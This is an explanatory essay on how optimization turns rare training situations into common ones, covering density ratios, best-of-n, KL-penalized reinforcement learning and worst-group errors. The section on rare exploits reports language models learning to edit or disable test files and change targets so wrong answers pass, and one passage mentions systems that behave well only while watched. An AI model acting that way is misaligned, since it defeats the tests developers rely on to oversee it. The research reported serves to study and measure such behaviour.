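# How optimization makes rare training situations common, and why novelty checks miss it

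## Entering new situations and meeting rare ones more often

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in a model's training data and those it meets in use. Many shifts are accidental. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, describe a tumour-identification model that learned from one hospital's tissue slides and may do badly on another's. Shifts can also come from an optimizer, which is any process that selects situations or outputs for a high score. Examples are a search that keeps the best-rated of many candidates and an opponent who looks for a weak spot.

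A shift can introduce situations with no counterpart in the training data, as when an image classifier trained on daylight photographs receives photographs taken at night. It can also change only how often each situation occurs, so that a case that made up one in a thousand training examples now makes up half of the inputs. Checking whether the training data contained anything similar to an input can catch the night photographs, but it misses the second kind of shift because the newly common inputs were already in the data. Optimizers can easily cause this second kind of shift, because they often choose among options that were already possible.

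### The terms

The training distribution, P, is the set of probabilities with which situations occur in the training data. The shifted distribution, Q, is the set of probabilities with which they occur once an optimizer chooses or influences them. The support of a distribution is the set of situations that have non-zero probability under it. The density ratio compares the two distributions one situation at a time:

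w(x) = Q(x) / P(x)

A ratio of 1 means that situation x is as common as before, a ratio of 50 that it is fifty times as common, and a ratio of 0 that it has vanished. (For continuous measurements, where any exact value has probability zero, Q(x) and P(x) are probability densities.)

Q leaves the support of P when it gives probability to situations that had none under P. The ratio is infinite there because its denominator is zero. In a frequency shift, everything possible under Q was already possible under P, so the ratio is finite everywhere, though it may be very large in places.

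Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, classify shifts by how the training support and the new support relate. The two may coincide, either may contain the other, or they may partly overlap. Frequency shifts are those in which the supports coincide or the training support is wider. Under these shifts, the training data are in principle enough to predict the new error rate. The average error under the new distribution Q is the sum of Q(x) times the error at x. Since Q(x) equals P(x) times w(x), this sum is also an average over the training distribution P, with each case weighted by w. This works only where P(x) is above zero. Fang and colleagues prove that once Q extends outside the training support, the weighted training average is lower than the true average error because cases outside the support contribute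 nothing to it, so the training data are no longer enough to predict the new error rate.

A density ratio can be finite everywhere and still have no upper limit. Suppose a measurement follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and the mean later moves to 1. Both curves cover the whole number line, so no new values have become possible. Yet the density ratio is about 12 at a value of 3 and about 245 at a value of 6, and it grows without limit at higher values. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, note more generally that the ratio of two bell curves can stay between fixed positive bounds only if the curves are identical.

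### A scorer and a rare set

In a hypothetical example, a trained model called the scorer rates candidate plans for some task. An optimizer meant to find good plans can only maximize this rating, which measures a plan's quality imperfectly. The rating is called a proxy score because it stands in for the plan's actual quality.

Among the training cases there is a rare set A, a group of plans with small but non-zero probability. It might be the plans that rely on some unusual tax exemption. A makes up 0.1% of the training cases. The scorer errs on 40% of the plans in A and on 0.1% of all other plans, so its average error in training is

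0.001 × 0.40 + 0.999 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14%.

That looks like a good scorer. Of the 0.14 percentage points, A supplies 0.04 and the ordinary plans supply the other 0.10.

The set-up also assumes that every plan in A has a higher proxy score than every plan outside it, so an optimizer with enough candidates will pick a plan in A. Finally, it assumes that the optimizer's choice within A is independent of whether the scorer is wrong about the plan, so the error rate there stays at 40% however strong the optimization is. This last assumption is generous, because an optimizer that also favoured the scorer's mistakes within A would do more damage. Leaving that effect out isolates the effect of a change in frequency.

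Suppose the optimizer raises the share of A from 0.1% to half. The density ratio is then 500 on A and about 0.5 elsewhere, and the weighted average from the previous section gives an error rate of about 20%. The ratio for A as a whole can't exceed 1,000, because A's share can't exceed 100%. None of these plans is new, unlike a plan in a language that never occurred in the training data. Such a plan would have an infinite density ratio, and we couldn't use the figures of 40% and 0.1% to predict how the scorer would treat it.

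### Evidence that the difference is practical

The two kinds of change respond to different remedies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who use the terms "in-support" and "out-of-support" shifts, tested this on pre-training, the practice of training a model on a large general dataset before adapting it to a task. They start from a theorem about a simple linear classifier whose training inputs all lie in a limited part of the space of possible inputs. The training data alone determine how the classifier behaves within that part, so its starting weights, which pre-training supplies, affect its behavior only on inputs outside it.

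They then altered ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, in four ways. Two of the changes introduced nothing new: a colour tint that accompanied certain labels in training stopped doing so, and the classes changed in frequency. The other two added tints absent from training and upside-down images. For each change, the researchers compared the accuracy of pre-trained models with the accuracy expected of models without pre-training that did equally well on ordinary images. The pre-trained models had a substantial advantage on the new tints and upside-down images, but almost none on the other two changes. Published models showed a similar pattern. On ImageNet-V2, a test set that closely resembles the original, the best of 55 pre-trained models gained just 1.80%, although the largest had a billion parameters and was trained on two billion image-text pairs.

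Cohen-Wang and colleagues call their result a rule of thumb, and it concerns image classifiers, but it is some evidence that broader experience won't fix every kind of shift. If 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, a classifier may come to rely on the background. If those proportions are then swapped, outdoor cats become nine times as common among cats. Any resulting errors would come from this change in frequency, since the training photographs already included outdoor cats.

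### What "in the support" means with finite data

Cohen-Wang and colleagues define an input as in the support if one could "reasonably" have drawn it from the training distribution, so the definition depends heavily on what "reasonably" means. People have only a finite sample from that distribution, and a sample can miss inputs that were possible. A sample of 1,000 training cases has about a 37% chance of containing no member of A, and with 5,000 cases the chance is below 1%.

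Looking for exact matches doesn't help either, because two plans of any substantial length will hardly ever match word for word. In practice, "in the support" means that the data contained something similar. Someone has to decide which features must be similar and how closely they must match (the resolution).

*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) makes resolution precise with a ratio. The ratio is the probability of landing in a ball of radius r around a situation under the shifted distribution, divided by the same probability under the training distribution. A large ball gives a ratio near 1 because it contains nearly everything under both distributions. As r shrinks towards zero, the ratio approaches the density ratio at the point, if there is one. Work in this line measures the severity of a shift by how fast the ratio can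 grow as r shrinks. A transfer exponent of 2, for example, means that the bound on the ratio quadruples each time the radius halves. A ratio can therefore be finite at every radius anyone could use and still have no finite limit, so whether such a shift has "left the support" depends on the radius at which one stops.

The choice of features has just as much effect. If we describe the plans in the running example only by their length, P and Q may look the same. Adding a feature for the tax exemption reveals a ratio of 500. If we describe each plan by its full text, practically every plan is new, even before any optimization.

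D'Amour and colleagues worked out how quickly this becomes a problem for studies that compare treated with untreated patients. Such studies need the two groups to overlap, which becomes harder as they record more facts about each patient. If the groups are of equal size and every patient has between a 10% and a 90% chance of treatment given all the recorded facts, the density ratio between the groups stays between 1/9 and 9. Their KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of that ratio, then cannot exceed about 1.76 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), however many facts are recorded. The divergence is the sum of what each fact adds to the ones before it, so with a hundred facts, the average contribution must be less than 0.018 nats. Unless nearly every fact adds very little to the difference between the groups, the ratio must go outside its bounds for some patients. D'Amour and colleagues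 conclude that analysts who assume a bounded ratio in high dimension are assuming more than they probably realize.

With many features, even data that have not shifted can look new. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, measured how often test images fall inside the convex hull of the training images, the smallest region without dents that encloses them all. They described ImageNet pictures by features from a pre-trained network. With 10 of these features, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 features 26% did, and with 30 only 1%. The test images were of the same kind as the training images, and current models classify such images well. A convex hull is only one way to draw the boundary, and a crude one, but the result shows that a model won't necessarily fail on a point outside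 the training data.

Language models present the opposite difficulty because their support includes every string, even gibberish. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the function that turns its internal scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. In *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) trace this to the training objective. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. It grows without limit as that probability nears zero, so training pushes the model to put a little probability on every word. The paper describes the model as a mixture of the true distribution of text, which has a narrow support, and a nearly uniform distribution over all words. Engineers often restore the zeros with a rule that drops words below some cut-off,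 so the edge of the support depends on the cut-off they choose. Hewitt and colleagues suggest a threshold around 0.0009, lower where many words are plausible.

If P is the unfiltered output of a language model, an optimizer that works on this output can therefore only cause a frequency shift in the formal sense. This fact has almost no practical use, because some strings are so improbable that no one would see them in a lifetime of sampling. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces formal support with a threshold. A question counts as accessible to a model if the chance of a verified correct answer exceeds some small number. If that chance is s, then n independent attempts produce at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n, so successes much rarer than one in n will usually go unseen.

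Wu and colleagues compared language models before and after reinforcement learning, here a form of training that rewards answers that pass an automatic check. On a hard graph-colouring task, this training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved every question when given 2,048 attempts at each. This is a frequency shift, because training made existing successes more common. Another trained model in the comparison, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its base model never solved within a sampling budget of thousands of attempts per question. This is also a frequency shift in the formal sense. The successes look new within that budget, but the base model might have solved some of the 48 questions with more attempts.

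Whether a change counts as leaving the support or as a frequency shift therefore depends on how the situations are described. Statistical tests on samples will not settle the question either, because, as Fang and colleagues observe, the standard tests for whether two samples differ are poor at showing whether the support has changed. But the distinction is clear enough to use once the features and the resolution are fixed. Set A is defined by a feature present in one training case in a thousand, so at that level of description its members are rare but familiar.

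### Where the distinction comes from

The density ratio entered the subject through statistics. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied cases such as sample surveys, in which the people who answer are distributed differently from the population of interest. In this situation, called covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. Shimodaira showed that if the statistical model is too simple to express the true relation, the best weight for each observation, given plenty of data, is w, the density of its input in the population divided by the density among the observations. Such a model can't fit every input well, so the input frequencies determine which inputs it should fit most closely. If the model can express the relation, equal weights are best.

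Researchers later used the same ratio to measure how far old data about a new policy can be trusted. In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act from a fixed record of past actions and cannot try out new ones. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) uses the field's term "concentrability coefficient" for the largest density ratio between what a policy would do and what the record contains. When this coefficient is large, the policy spends its time in situations that the record barely covers. Here optimization already causes the shift, since the policy comes from a search for high reward.

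AI safety researchers approached the problem by considering the harm it could cause. Classical guarantees in learning theory assume that training and test cases are independent draws from one distribution, and they bound the average error. A catastrophic behaviour that occurs once in a million training cases barely changes that average. If deployment makes its trigger common, the behaviour becomes common too, and the guarantee no longer applies because the cases no longer come from the training distribution.

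Some safety discussions go further and imagine a system that can tell training from real use and behaves well until a mistake would matter. "Distribution shift" may not be the right name for this problem, since the concern remains even for idealized learners whose guarantees don't assume a fixed distribution. The scorer in the running example makes more errors without being able to tell training from real use. It treats each kind of plan exactly as it did in training, but its error rate rises from 0.14% to 20% because the mix of plans has changed.

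## How optimization makes rare situations common

In the running example, the scorer's error rate rose from 0.14% to 20% because an optimizer raised the share of plans in A from 0.1% to 50%. Common optimization methods can easily cause a change of that size. The first calculations below still assume that every plan in A has a higher proxy score than every plan outside it.

### Choosing the best of n candidates

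Best-of-n sampling is among the simplest optimizers. A base model, whose outputs follow the training distribution P, generates n candidates independently, and the procedure keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The winner belongs to A whenever at least one candidate does. If p is the probability of A under P, all n candidates miss A with probability (1 − p)^n, so the frequency of A among the winners is

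Q(A) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.1%, this gives A a frequency among the winners of about 1% for n = 10, 9.5% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. The frequency passes 50% at n = 693. At n = 1,000, the density ratio is about 632 on A and about 0.37 on all other plans. While A is still rare among the winners, the ratio on A is close to n, so doubling the number of candidates nearly doubles the frequency of A.

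A plan has to be among the n candidates to win, so best-of-n can make it at most n times as likely as before. For the same reason, best-of-n never selects a plan outside the support of P, however large n is. It changes the mix of winning plans but not the base model, which still produces a plan in A once in a thousand attempts. Anyone who inspected the model's raw output would see the usual mix.

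### Keeping the top fraction

A developer may instead generate many outputs, keep the best-scoring fraction q and train the next model on them. The kept outputs stay in the same proportions to one another, so each has a density ratio of 1/q, and each discarded output has a ratio of 0. Keeping the top 1% raises A from 0.1% to 10%, keeping the top 0.2% raises it to half, and keeping the top 0.1% leaves only A.

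The effect of selection multiplies over repeated rounds. Suppose the developer keeps the top 10% of outputs, trains a model that reproduces them in the same proportions, samples from that model and again keeps the top 10%. A's share of the outputs is 10 times its original share after one round, 100 times after two and 1,000 times after three, by which time every output is in A. Real training would reproduce the proportions only roughly, but several rounds of a filter that looks lenient can still add up to severe selection.

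### Maximizing reward with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the model's own probabilities. Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, equal to a coefficient β times the KL divergence. The training then looks for the distribution Q that maximizes

(average score under Q) − β × (average of log w under Q).

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't improve the total. This requires score(x) − β log w(x) to have the same value for every output, which gives

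w(x) = exp(score(x) / β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, treat this weighting as a soft version of best-of-n. When a procedure applies it to n candidates, it becomes ordinary best-of-n as β shrinks towards zero.

Because of the exponential, modest changes in β can have large effects. Suppose every plan in A scores one point higher than every plan outside A, and scores don't otherwise differ. With β = 0.2, a plan in A becomes about 148 times more likely relative to a plan outside A, and A's total probability rises from 0.1% to 13%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and A's total probability rises to 96%. At any positive β, Q stays inside the support of P, because giving probability to an output that has none under P would incur an infinite penalty.

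Wu and colleagues consider the case where an answer scores 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The probability of every correct answer to a question then grows by the same factor, so the correct answers keep their relative proportions. They also show that this shift toward correct answers doesn't always make the output less varied. If the chance of a correct answer is 10% and correct answers gain ninefold in weight relative to incorrect ones, the result is an even split, which is more varied. Applying the same weighting to an even split gives 90% correct and 10% incorrect, which is less varied.

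### Many small changes that multiply

An agent that acts over many steps reaches most situations through a sequence of choices. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the density ratio of the path is the product of the ratios at each step. If a state lies at the end of 40 choices and training makes each of them 1.2 times as likely, the state becomes

1.2^40 ≈ 1,470

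times as frequent.

Suppose the agent used to make each of these choices 80% of the time and now makes it 96% of the time. At any one step it usually does what it did before, but it now completes the whole path in about one attempt in five, up from about one in 7,500. (If several paths lead to the same state, the multiplication applies to each path separately and the results are added.) The effect can be even larger in text, because a single answer can run to thousands of tokens. Multiplying the probability of each of 1,000 tokens by 1.01 makes the passage about 21,000 times as likely.

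### Garrabrant's argument

*Optimization Amplifies* (Garrabrant, 2018) makes the general argument using a large collection of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Garrabrant puts the chance that a randomly chosen number exceeds 4 at about 0.006%, but that figure also includes values below -4, and the chance of exceeding 4 is about 0.003%. The largest number in the collection, however, will almost certainly exceed 4. The best-of-n formula gives a probability of about 96% for 100,000 draws and practically 100% for a million. Values above 4 were already possible before selection, so this is a pure frequency shift.

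His other example concerns small errors in the target. An optimizer draws numbers uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and picks the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, its choice is near 0 about as often as near 1. With very many draws, its choice is almost certain to be near 1, because 1 is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is. If the target is 0.501 instead, an optimizer with very many draws almost always picks a number near 0. An error of 0.002 in the target therefore hardly matters when optimization is weak (few draws) but reverses the result when it is strong (many draws).

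Garrabrant concludes that AI alignment needs some of the precision of mathematics. Experiments work well for distinguishing a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, but strong optimization can make the difference between 99.99% and 100% matter. He doesn't ask for certainty that a system is safe, because he considers that standard impossibly high. He also stresses that the problem doesn't require an opponent, since any optimization changes small probabilities.

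However, optimization makes a rare set common only if its members tend to score highly. If the proxy score is unrelated to membership of A, A's share of the chosen plans stays at 0.1% for any number of candidates. If every plan in A ranks below every other plan, choosing the better of two candidates cuts that share to one in a million. In Garrabrant's first example, the rare property is what the optimizer selects for. The argument applies to errors only if there is some reason to expect them near the top of the ranking.

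### Why selection favours errors

One reason is that choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed by that much on average. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper, and EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example. The average disappointment grows to about 1.5 with ten options, 2.5 with a hundred and 3.2 with a thousand. If the options differ in real value, part of a high estimate reflects quality and the overestimate is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

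The same effect can push a rare set to the top of a ranking even if its members are no better than anything else. Suppose that A no longer outranks everything and that all plans are equally good, with a true score of 0. The scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on ordinary plans and 2 on plans in A, perhaps because it was trained on few of them. A still makes up 0.1% of all plans, but it makes up about 42% of those that score above 4 and about 96% of those that score above 5. Only about one plan in 18,000 scores above 4, so finding one takes strong optimization. Every such plan is overrated by at least 4 points.

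Selection can therefore make A more common and also increase the proportion of mistakes within it, although the running example leaves out the second effect. Hsu and colleagues describe the same problem for language models. As n grows, best-of-n depends more on the highest scores, where a reward model (a trained model that supplies the proxy score) may systematically overrate responses.

### Does reinforcement learning only reweight?

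The KL formula describes an ideal result, and real training might differ from it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but their base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

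A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, so Yue and colleagues also read the reasoning. The base model solved 25 of the hardest problems they checked in one benchmark, and for 24 of them it produced at least one valid line of reasoning. In another test, on only two problems, the base model assigned the trained model's answers about as much probability as the more likely of its own answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made existing lines of reasoning more common. They acknowledge that random tokens would eventually form a correct answer given an astronomically large number of attempts. Their evidence supports their conclusion because the base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts.

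Wu and colleagues compared ProRL-1.5B-v2 with its base model question by question. The trained model solved 48 questions that the base model had missed but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Ideal reweighting can't cause such losses. If training multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor of at least 1, the chance of success in any number of attempts can't fall. So something in real training must make some correct answers rarer.

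In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a mathematical model in which a language model first chooses a strategy and then carries it out, and a preference for a strategy carries over from training problems to similar ones. A strategy that works on the training problems can then crowd out one that another problem requires. The same process can also make a rare but valid strategy more common. If the success rate on a problem rises from 1 in 10,000 attempts to 1 in 1,000, the chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts rises from about 10% to 64%. Training can therefore raise or lower the number of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts without changing the set of available strategies.

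Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies a model used before and after training, on 240 questions with 16 answers each. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used a faster search.

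How confidently we can call such a strategy new depends on how much 16 answers can rule out. By Wu and colleagues' general formula, the success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) after n independent attempts without a success, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
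| 8,192 | 0.037% |

A strategy absent from 16 answers may therefore have had a probability of up to 17%, so the faster search could have become common with a density ratio of only about 4.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared twenty trained models with their base models, taking eight answers to each problem. The trained models solved 144 physics problems that their base models did not, but only 3.5% of these cases held up when Yang took more samples or read the answers. Most of the improvement had other sources. Where the base models often ran out of tokens, the trained models' gains and losses came mainly from how often they finished within the limit. Where the base models already finished, the trained models were right more often. All the base models already wrote out long reasoning, so the result may not apply to models that don't.

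Researchers can also control what a model learns before reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on forward reasoning, backward reasoning or both, then trained with reinforcement learning. The model fine-tuned on both learned to match the strategy to the problem, and its single-attempt accuracy became nearly perfect. Training did not improve forward reasoning on problems that call for working backwards. The paper attributes the mixed model's success to the range of strategies in its fine-tuning data, from which reinforcement learning could select.

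Other experiments have produced behaviour that was new for practical purposes. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a base model solved none of 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each, but after reinforcement learning in stages it solved the whole family of puzzles. If the attempts were independent, the base model's average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. The stages probably matter, because a reward for complete solutions can't strengthen anything until the model produces one. In a small training run by Yang, the model's success rate on a problem rose only after it had answered that problem correctly.

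*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) partly reconciles these results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 above the base model's level only when pre-training had covered the task thinly and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. This fits Yue and colleagues' results, since mathematics and programming are common in pre-training data. But reinforcement learning seems to have limits even on unfamiliar tasks. On problems in *OMEGA* (2025) that require a new kind of solution, accuracy after reinforcement learning was low and often 0%.

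The answer also depends on the level of description. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studies agents that search for information. After reinforcement learning, 83.9% of the agent's sequences matched nothing in the base model's attempts at the same problem, but the paper interprets the change as reweighting because the underlying strategies were much the same. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) studies the model's internal features. Most of the features it links to reasoning already existed and grew stronger, but 13 rose from near zero during training, which the paper takes as evidence that training built new features. Those 13 may still have been present before training, with effects too small to measure.

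Together, these experiments suggest that on familiar tasks reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model produces behaviours it already had, and that on less familiar tasks it can raise a success rate from near zero. Since a language model assigns some probability to every string, even the strongest evidence of new behaviour is compatible with a shift in frequency, though training would have to make the behaviour thousands of times more likely.

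### Rare exploits that grew during training

Reinforcement learning can amplify a way of cheating just as it amplifies a correct solution. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of attempts and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.1. Its share is only about 3% after 36 steps, but it reaches half after 73 steps and 97% after 109. A developer would see hardly any sign of the exploit during the first third of this run, although its odds were growing at the same rate throughout.

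*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test that allows such growth to be measured exactly. A model must combine given numbers to reach a target, using one file that states the problem and another that tests the answer. It can pass honestly or alter either file so that a wrong answer passes. The researchers first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 examples from a stronger model. They had kept every example that passed the test, and 1.2% of these cheated. The models still almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began. The worst affected then learned to cheat within 100 steps, and one of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating in 85% of sampled answers, about 70 times the share in the fine-tuning data. When it always chose its most probable next token, it cheated in 96% of answers.

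The idealized KL formula doesn't fully explain this growth. A successful exploit earns the same reward as a correct solution, so under the formula the ratio of cheating to honest solutions on each puzzle would stay the same. But some models in the experiment switched from correct solutions to cheating. This is probably because disabling the test works on every puzzle, while each honest solution works on only one. Rewards from many puzzles would then strengthen the same exploit, much as preferences for a strategy carry over between problems in Cheng and colleagues' model.

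Cheating did not always spread. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and the others improved at the actual task. Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated even after the fine-tuning. With 2,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating, the models given 5% were the slowest to start cheating. Llama-3.2-3B eventually cheated about 80% of the time whatever the share, but cheating in Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% when the share was 5% and at roughly half when it was larger.

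When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated, it almost always disabled the test, which was among the tricks in its fine-tuning data. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had no such fine-tuning, and when it cheated, it always changed the target to a number it could reach. So an exploit can become common even if the developer's fine-tuning data contained no example of it. The smaller model may have occasionally changed the target from the start, and its final cheating rate of about 60% doesn't show whether it did.

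Released models show a similar difference. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two models built from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on fine-tuning with examples, exploited the tasks in 0.4–0.8% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, did so in 12–16% of cases, or 15 to 40 times as often. But the two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

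An exploit with a higher initial rate does not always take over sooner. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on programming tasks that contained loopholes, and recorded the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploited a loophole. This step varied even between runs with identical settings. Chance probably matters most at the start, because training can't strengthen an exploit before the model has tried it. If the exploit appears in 0.1% of attempts, a batch of 16 attempts has a 1.6% chance of containing it, and a batch of 64 has a 6.2% chance. Deng and colleagues found that exploits took over sooner when the model made more attempts per task and when tasks were ordered from easy to hard.

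They also built a simulator that predicts the takeover from a few smaller runs. It multiplies the initial probability of each type of behaviour by the exponential of a learned quantity and rescales the results, which is the same form as the KL formula. Ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model were enough to predict the median takeover step for a 4-billion-parameter model with an error of about 11%. This suggests that reweighting describes the growth of exploits well, at least at a coarse level. The simulator distinguishes only correct answers, exploits and everything else, so it would count an exploit that no model had tried before as just another exploit.

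## Why errors gather on rare situations and ordinary tests miss them

An optimizer that makes a rare set common does damage only if the model performs badly on that set. In the running example, we assumed that the scorer errs on 40% of the plans in A but on only 0.1% of the others. Ordinary training can produce such a gap in several ways, which often act together.

### How the gap arises

Training usually minimizes the average loss, a measure of error over all the training cases, so each kind of situation counts in proportion to its frequency. If the scorer learned from 10,000 cases, about 10 of them came from A. Getting every plan in A right would lower the scorer's average error by only 0.04 percentage points, from 0.14% to 0.10%. A developer who watches the average could easily mistake that for noise. But once the scorer handles ordinary plans well, about 29% of its remaining errors come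 from A, so a model with spare capacity would keep improving on A.

But ten examples may be too few to learn from. The precision of a statistical estimate grows with the square root of the number of examples, so anything the scorer estimates from 10 plans is about 32 times as noisy as the same estimate from 9,990. The number of examples also varies by chance, and about 7% of training sets of this size would contain five or fewer plans from A.

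A model of limited capacity has to make errors somewhere. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the example of a linear model fitted to data from a curve. Minimising average loss tends to leave the errors on rare cases, because an improvement on ordinary plans counts 999 times as much as an equal improvement on A. Suppose the scorer could avoid all errors on A, but only by erring on 0.15% of ordinary plans instead of 0.1%. Its average error would rise from 0.14% to 0.15%, so training would not make the change. But if half of the plans came from A, the changed scorer would err on less than 0.1% of all plans and the original on 20%.

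A model may also rely on a shortcut, a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but isn't the reason for it. For example, the scorer might learn that a lower tax bill means a better plan. That works for most ordinary plans, but a plan that claims the unusual exemption shows a low tax bill whether or not it qualifies, so the scorer would overrate the plans that don't qualify. A single shortcut could therefore both push A up the ranking and cause the errors there.

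### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured such gaps in image classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They made a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A classifier that used only the background would be right 95% of the time but wrong on all 56. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a classifier could use gender as a shortcut.

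After standard training, the classifiers got at least 99.9% of the training images right in every group. On new images, average accuracy was 97.3% for Waterbirds and 94.8% for CelebA, but accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% and 41.1%, respectively. These errors are hard to see in the average because a 40% error rate on a group as small as the 56 waterbirds lowers it by only about half a percentage point.

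The models had fitted the training images in every group, but what they had learned about the rare groups didn't carry over to new images. Limited capacity therefore can't explain these errors. Sagawa and colleagues then restricted the models with a strong penalty on large weights (the network's adjustable numbers), so they could no longer fit everything. On CelebA, average accuracy rose to 95.8% while worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8%. A developer choosing between the two CelebA models by average accuracy would have picked the one with the lower worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, and the restricted model got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right. With less capacity, the models lost accuracy on rare groups, where errors have little effect on the average.

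### Giving rare cases more weight

An obvious remedy is to make rare cases count for more, and Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways to do this. One draws training examples from each group equally often. The other, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss. They also added a third dataset, MultiNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models can use words such as "never" as a shortcut because these words often appear in contradictions. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, with the penalty and stopping time tuned for each method.

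| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Sampling the groups equally did nearly as well on the image datasets but made results on MultiNLI slightly worse, apparently because it gave the rare group too much weight and the others too little.

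Models can also generalize worse on small groups. In one Waterbirds model trained with group DRO, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test images for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Adding a term to each group's loss that is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Both methods require developers to know which groups matter, so a developer who has never thought of the tax exemption would have no label for it. Approximate knowledge can be enough, however. In one CelebA test, the researchers replaced gender with a related label, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the exact groups and 37.8% under ordinary training.

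Reweighting can also fail when the developer knows the groups. Under standard training on CelebA, group DRO left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%, exactly where it was without it. Byrd and Lipton had already studied why weights can lose their effect in large networks. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and made errors on one class count up to 256 times as much as errors on the other. The weights changed the networks' answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data their effect had almost vanished. For a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models gave the same label. Among networks that differed only in their random starting values, the figure was 78%. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine networks, which probably makes agreement easier.)

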